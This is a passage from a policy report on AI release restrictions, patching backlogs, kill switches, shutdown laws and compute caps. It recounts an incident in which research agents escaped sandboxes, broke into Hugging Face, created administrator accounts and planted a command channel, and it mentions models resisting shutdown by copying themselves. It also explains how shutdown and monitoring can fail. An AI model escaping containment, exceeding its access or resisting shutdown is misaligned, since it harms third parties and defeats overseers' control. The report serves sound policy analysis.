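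On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, to the public.

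According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 came only two months after the April announcement, so the four months presumably began before it.

### How the US government became involved

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before general release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the controls but had to take both models offline, Fortune (2026) reported. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

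The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives one reason why officials might have intervened. If people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, they would have much of what Anthropic had considered too risky to release in Mythos 5.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies and hoped to release the model broadly within weeks.

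OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it had "shared" the participants with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more strongly to staff, writing that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not name the companies. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI does not want government-controlled access to become the norm.

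### Anthropic's autumn pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed its next training run. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) says the aim is to improve testing and hardening so that people cannot easily misuse the models. The pause is to last until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. This condition, like the one Anthropic set in May, depends on the company's own safeguards and not on how well others have prepared.

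The pause does not bind Anthropic's competitors, so by itself it cannot stop a comparable model from reaching attackers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices spread because recruits, customers and the media reward them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This may work for practices that cost little, but a competitor that copies the pause gives up sales.

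### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The best public figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded an early version:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
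| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported, with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. Maintainers patched about 23 of these flaws a week between the two dates, and at that rate the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear. The true backlog is smaller, because some of the 3,225 November reports that had no independent check will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release quietly.

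VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at only 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products.

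VulnCheck's count of duplicates may matter more. Between 8 September and 2 November, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover it first. If that explains most of the increase, Anthropic's lead in finding these flaws was already disappearing, and attackers could have found them too.

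Companies repair their own software much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but there is no public total of fixes. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. For much of this work, then, having people available to make repairs matters more than having the most capable model.

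Many open-source maintainers don't have those people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Volunteers at the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that there were no emergencies and that the team still published a record 34 vulnerabilities in September. Poor reports add to the load. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had labelled "confirmed", and was left with one of low severity.

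Several projects are now trying to relieve the bottleneck. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the software company Red Hat had repaired 400 open-source flaws by October. Anthropic has also created a faster route, *OSS Scanner*, which sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. It is meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves maintainers to check the reports, so it would be a poor choice for a project like OpenJS.

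### Preparing society for models that everyone has

Even if a staged release goes well, comparable models will eventually be widely available. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm such models can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on aligning every model or stopping its spread. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that some developers use no safeguards, and that people can cheaply remove the safeguards other developers use.

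Recent attacks support this view. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

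Good practice includes requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing secure default settings and keeping detailed logs. These measures help even when a patch is late. They also don't require access to a restricted model, so an organisation outside Glasswing can adopt them today.

However, the agency's finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and most of the attackers were probably not using anything as capable as Mythos. VulnCheck's data, which have a similar limit, include evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The others may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time.

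Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, which limits how quickly AI can transform society. The same slowness delays defences, as the patching backlog shows. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute described fields where the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, partly because mistakes there are dangerous. A hospital that is slow to adopt a new diagnostic tool may be just as slow to replace vulnerable computers. This is a reason to start early and to use a restricted period for more than patching software.

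### Defenders who are left outside

The security company Propelex objected that central banks, government agencies, health systems and operators of critical infrastructure were outside Glasswing, and that the programme did not reduce their exposure. The second claim is overstated, because a hospital that uses Windows or Firefox benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs them. But Glasswing's partners will not repair software that only the hospital uses. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the original flaw, so an organisation outside the programme that installs updates slowly can be worse off than before.

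Admitting more defenders reduces this problem but creates more opportunities for leaks. According to Propelex, a group of Discord users gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its early preview. A developer could instead keep the model to itself and offer to scan outsiders' software, so that they receive reports but cannot direct the model. The outsiders would still need people to act on the reports.

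### The power to choose who gets access

Early access is valuable, so whoever grants it can use it to favour friends or punish critics. The GPT-5.6 preview had weak protections against this, because the public did not know which companies had access or why officials had approved them. Even a fair process could help large companies most, because they are the easiest to vet.

Anthropic does better with its open-source scanner by publishing the factors it considers, such as how many other projects depend on the software and whether the software handles untrusted data from the internet. The organisers of a government preview could also publish their criteria, explain refusals to applicants, allow appeals and set an end date. Some participants might need to stay secret, but an independent body could still review the decisions about them.

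Without officials, the decision to release a model would rest with companies that profit from it. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but without overly broad powers. What happened in June was closer to case-by-case licensing, with few public rules about when a company would receive a licence.

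### When the danger comes from the model itself

Patching software gives some protection against a rogue agent, which may need to exploit the same flaws as a human attacker. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so no limit on customers' access could have prevented the attack. A developer can still use a model internally while holding back its release, and the July accident began with internal use.

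Resilience also depends on people having time to notice damage and respond. A system far more capable than people might find new flaws faster than people could patch the old ones, or do something irreversible before anyone noticed. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, so they do not rely on resilience alone. They also take seriously that AI may automate AI research, and plan to measure how close it is. Their case for resilience is much stronger for misuse, where the attackers are people with limited time and money.

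## Stopping a system that is already running

Holding back a release does not stop a model that is already running, whether inside the company or in customers' products. If that model starts causing harm, someone has to shut it down. People often call the means of doing this a kill switch, after the switch that stops every machine in a factory. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that for AI this is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Switching off one server is easier than working out which servers to switch off, reaching the people who control them and making sure that nothing is still running.

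### Where a system can be stopped

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) sorts the options for stopping a running system by level, from the hardware it runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. At each level, whoever has technical control of the switch may not be the developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions, and the broad ones usually disrupt more innocent people.

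| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Suspend one account | Close the whole service | Every customer's work |
| Software | Whoever runs the agent | End one run | End all runs of that kind | Harmless runs |
| Network | Data-centre operators and internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Unrelated services at those addresses |
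| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip running the model | Other programs on those chips |
| Power | The data-centre operator or electricity company | Switch off one rack of servers | Switch off the building | Everything in the building |

If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can probably deal with it by restricting access. Responding to an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require companies that have never worked together to take several broader actions at once.

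### Choosing what to stop

Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that a responder has to answer, which amount to four steps:

1. Find out where the incident is coming from.
2. Choose the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will stop it.
3. Reach whoever controls the switch.
4. Confirm that it worked.

Suppose an agent attacking a bank gets its instructions from a model on the developer's servers. If all its requests come through one account, the developer can suspend that account without affecting anyone else. If the agent has stolen other customers' login details, it can continue through their accounts, and the developer may have to restrict a whole group of customers while it investigates. The bank can help by checking whether the attack has stopped.

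The first step can take days, and the harm may spread in the meantime, so it may be better to stop too much at first and restore the harmless parts later. This is much easier if the company has already decided who may do it. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, tells Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

### How OpenAI shut down its research models

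OpenAI had to take these steps in July 2026, after its agents had escaped from their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face. On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in accounts connected with the shared package service. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, the cyber test, but did not yet know about the link to Hugging Face. The shutdown then widened over ten days:

- **19 and 20 July:** OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs. In the first hours of 20 July, staff ended six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked the test from running at all and cut back the research environment's outside connections.
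- **23 July:** By this date, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down. OpenAI also locked down the weights.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model, and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family. It had been handling little traffic.

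Stopping the test first and widening the shutdown as the evidence grew was a reasonable way to limit disruption. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products, even though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, had taken part in the attack.

The confirmation of the shutdown was much weaker. OpenAI found the last checkpoint six days after staff had reported everything shut down. A copy that handles few requests is easy to miss in usage figures, so a developer needs a complete list of the model's copies and a way to search for any unlisted ones. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task.

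Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. At Hugging Face, agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Shutting down OpenAI's models would stop them from sending commands, but someone else might find the command channel and use it. So the companies also had to replace stolen passwords and keys and rebuild compromised machines.

### What a legal deadline would have changed

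A law requiring OpenAI to shut down the models within hours of discovering the problem would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, six days before the alarm that led to the shutdown. The law could have shortened the period from 19 to 29 July, when some of the models were still running, but only if OpenAI knew where all of them were. A tight deadline might also lead a company to confirm a shutdown before it is complete.

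The law would have mattered more if it had required a test to stop after any breach of isolation. On-call staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June, and this requirement would have ended it two weeks before the intrusion.

But stopping quickly would not have been enough. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, the day staff discovered the break-in, which would probably have met a deadline of hours, but agents got back onto the internet soon after the cyber tests restarted. A useful law would therefore also need a condition for restarting, such as an independent check that the agents can't get out by another route. OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work whether its models can resume, with network restrictions and extra monitoring.

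### Slowing the chips down

A complete shutdown is a drastic response to a system that only might be dangerous. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes AI chips with built-in controls that can slow a model while it runs. The controls would have no software interface, so neither a model nor a person using the computer could turn them off through software.

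They work by slowing the chip's memory. A chip has to fetch a model's weights and other data before it can do arithmetic with them, and if the data arrive late, the processing cores sit idle. The effect depends on what the model is doing. When it reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and reuses the same data many times, so it benefits from a large cache, which is fast memory close to the cores. When it writes a reply, it produces one token at a time and does little arithmetic with each piece of data, so the cores have less work to do while they wait for more.

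Ma and Forzani measured four controls in a simulation of NVIDIA's A100 chip:

| Restriction | Loss of speed when reading a prompt | Loss of speed when writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the main cache to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Make the main cache take eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Cut the rate at which the main cache sends data to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Cut access to the cores' own fast memory to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

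An 80% loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. No single restriction in the table slows both kinds of work that much, so an operator would probably combine the first two. Most other programs tested, such as scientific calculations and graphics, slowed far less than the language models, but switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

Each control would need at most roughly 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible number for such a chip. The slowest to take full effect, the cut in cache size, took about 80,000 clock cycles. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's speed, although the paper gives the figure as 50 milliseconds.

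Nobody has yet built a chip with these controls, and the simulation covered only one model of chip. Ma and Forzani expect similar results on newer chips because those also depend heavily on memory. The controls would not help with chips already in data centres. The controls also need something else to detect the danger and send a trustworthy signal. If the signal came from outside the chip, the chip would have to check that it was genuine, and attackers might try to block the signal.

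A throttled agent can still do harm. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from running their first program on a Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. At one-fifth of the speed, this might have taken up to 65 hours, but the extra time would have helped only if someone was watching. An operator could also make up for the lost speed by dividing the work among five times as many chips. Throttling is most useful for giving staff time to investigate a warning. If they already know that an agent is attacking someone, they should stop it.

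Nitzberg suggests a stricter design in which each data-centre chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Blocking the message would stop the chip instead of keeping it running. However, a fault at the office that sends the messages could shut down every chip that relies on them.

### Who could order a shutdown

Companies have reasons not to use a shutdown switch even when they have one. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, points out in Hall's article that a shutdown costs money and may help competitors. This is the main argument for letting a government order a shutdown.

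The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training and development used over $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

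Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- a system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hid an ability, intention or action from those monitoring it;
- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

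The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the government had no power to intervene. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but that question should be settled before an emergency. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the gap. The bill would let the cybersecurity agency change which companies and systems the law covers, but not the definition of an incident.

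The bill does not set a deadline in hours either. After an order, a company would have to carry out some of its duties "as soon as practicable", such as saving the model's weights and confirming that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Other governments and lawmakers have been less specific. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, reports that the request failed, though this did not necessarily end the bill. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

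California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom named four advisers on 23 September. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a required shutoff among the proposals they will consider, but does not specify who could use the switch or what evidence its use would require.

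The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The title comes from the argument that a British switch would not protect people from superintelligence built in the US. The argument holds for systems on American servers, but a British switch could stop an agent running in a British data centre.

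| Proposal or decision | Power to order a shutdown | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Homeland Security, after one of the four listed incidents | Introduced on 23 July 2026; in committee in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Kennedy's bill calls for a kill switch | Fast-track request blocked in September |
| California's executive order | None yet | Advisers considering a required shutoff |
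| UK government's decision | None | Calls for a switch rejected in September |

### Copies in other places

A shutdown order works only on computers controlled by someone willing to obey it. Vermeer calls a local switch "technically trivial", since staff can unplug a cable, but says that shutting AI down globally would be almost impossible. Someone who has stolen or downloaded a model's weights can keep running it, and a government may not know where the chips are. Semafor reports that models have sometimes resisted shutdown, including by trying to copy themselves or disable the switch.

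This is a strong objection to relying on a switch after a model has spread, but a weaker objection to having one. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies while their models ran on OpenAI's own servers, where OpenAI could stop them. Vermeer likewise thinks local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. A switch is most useful before anyone has copied the weights.

### Hospitals and other services that depend on a model

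If a hospital uses a model to prioritise urgent cases, suddenly switching it off could harm patients. The House bill tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, and to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version may have the same flaw, so an essential service would be safer with a backup from another developer or a way for staff to work without AI. TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider a supplier's ability to throttle or stop its AI when they negotiate contracts.

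An order to restrict a system for some users can lead its developer to shut it down for everyone. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals only. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer can limit a shutdown to certain users only if it has built the necessary controls beforehand.

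### Officials who misuse the power

An official could use a shutdown order to punish a company or help its rival. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill covers the first two points fairly well but is too broad on the third, because its definition of loss of control requires no minimum harm. An agent that cheated on a routine programming task could meet that definition.

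The bill requires an order to be proportionate and the Secretary to report it to Congress. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to a federal appeals court. But the order would stay in force during the Secretary's review, and if the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail automatically. A competitor could win many customers in that time. Orders that expired after a few days unless a court renewed them would be harder to abuse.

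Without a shutdown law, officials can still use other powers, as the Commerce Department did in June. A law with clear evidence requirements and a quick appeal could therefore protect companies better than the current situation, provided that officials could not avoid it by using export controls.

### A switch that nobody has tested

Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already use standardised emergency shutdown systems. AI developers have much less experience with shutting systems down in an emergency. The House bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, but not to practise it. Its published standards for shutdown would be voluntary, and the audit would come only after an emergency order.

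A developer could practise shutdowns on a model that few people use. Staff would start several copies in different places without telling the response team where, then order the team to stop them all. The developer could measure how long it took to stop the last copy, how many copies the team missed and what else stopped working. The team should also practise with its main contact unavailable and with a monitoring system that wrongly reports success. OpenAI's experience suggests hiding at least one copy that receives almost no traffic.

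## Limiting training compute and the pace of development

A shutdown order can only stop a model that already exists. Governments and companies could act earlier by limiting how large a model developers train or how quickly they move from one generation to the next.

### Four proposals

People who want to slow AI down may mean any of four things:

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Effect on progress |
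|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Tell officials about any training run above a certain size | None directly |
| Hard cap | Keep every run below a fixed size | Stops larger runs, but not better methods |
| Halt | Stop making leading models more capable, for a set time or until certain conditions hold | Stops it while the halt lasts |
| Pacing | Keep improving models, but more slowly | Slows it |

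Reporting thresholds already exist. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The other three overlap. A low enough cap amounts to a halt. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count a temporary pause as one way of pacing, while others use "pacing" only for progress that continues. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want.

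### Why limits usually count computing power

A developer can't know before training how dangerous a model will be, but it can work out how much compute the training will take. Large runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few factories. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer places to watch when enforcing limits on training than when enforcing limits on use.

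There are two common ways to estimate a run's total. One starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a neural network takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

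The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, which an inspector can do without seeing the model. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format often used for training, and might average 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

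### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would use a hard cap to bring about a halt. Its researchers think companies will probably build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules:

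| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Officials must approve and monitor it, and it may use only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The cap that Scher and colleagues propose is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest recent training runs. It would make it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B again, two models with public weights that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a cap that was too high could be disastrous. Negotiators could change the cap, and people could keep using existing models.

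Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the outright ban, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, the threshold for the approval rule. The chip limit would therefore support the ban much better than it would support the approval rule.

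The draft also prohibits research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to enforce. It exempts safe AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would verify its members' compliance and pressure countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They admit that the political will does not exist, and suggest building up to an agreement in stages, starting with openness between governments.

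The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include:

- an alignment research field that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- a single, globally monitored project to continue development carefully.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. These conditions leave much to judgement. Researchers couldn't test their methods on a superintelligence beforehand, so any consensus would have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker models. Governments tired of the halt could declare the conditions met, while those that benefited from it could keep asking for more evidence.

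### How quickly a cap wears out

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fit under a cap of 10^24 after t years, where:

t = log(100) / log(r)

The rate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the system fits under the cap | Time until 16 H100s could train it within a year |
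|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 13.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) studies newer models and estimates 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the estimates for different levels of ability are combined. Overall, it expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

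Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and ability tests go out of date too quickly to show a long trend. Published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that better algorithms bring only a 1.6-fold gain a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from better data, and its tenfold guess includes post-training. A developer under a cap could use all of these improvements, so the broader measure is the right one for judging the cap. Tenfold is a better guess than threefold on that measure, although both numbers are too uncertain to plan around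 with much confidence.

Progress has also sped up in 2026. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this figure doesn't directly measure how fast training efficiency is improving. The speedup may be a one-off. gw (2026) suggests in a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once.

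There is better evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that capabilities there are already advancing at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much. If so, the current rate of progress is probably higher than the rates measured on older models.

A cap might still last longer than the table suggests, because it could also slow the improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training gets larger. According to Epoch AI, one comparison in the paper found a modern network design 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who could train only small models would miss some of these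 gains.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is probably small because companies seem to measure their progress often. But Davidson is asking whether software can improve rapidly by itself, and a cap that cut the largest training runs a hundredfold could matter more.

Some of the fastest gains came from distilling stronger models. Under the draft agreement, today's leading models would stay in use, so developers could keep learning from them. Once developers had matched those models, they would have nothing stronger to copy, and progress might slow.

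### Limiting research as well

Governments could keep lowering the cap, but if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the cap would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within three years, below the size of some runs that initially need no approval. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

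Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for limiting research. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Second, a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute, which would make the cap irrelevant.

They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". One difficulty is deciding what to ban. If much of the progress comes from better data, a team that cleans medical records for a hospital's AI may develop a technique that also helps train a general model.

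The restrictions could also obstruct safety work. Training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would require official approval. Under the draft, inspectors would also treat a new training method in a medium-sized run as evidence of prohibited research. Gradient routing, which confines risky knowledge to removable parts of a network, was once a new training method. The draft could exempt safety research, but someone would then have to decide which research qualifies.

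Enforcement would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers can move abroad, and governments may refuse to open secret programmes to inspectors. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI can do the research. That may be the most serious problem, given how much of the work AI already does.

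Governments that track researchers and decide which computer science research is legal could also abuse that power. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the restrictions long before the danger was near.

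### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down without stopping. His first reason, given in September, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents, which alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

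His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

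In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the abilities of later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

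Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

### How much time this would gain

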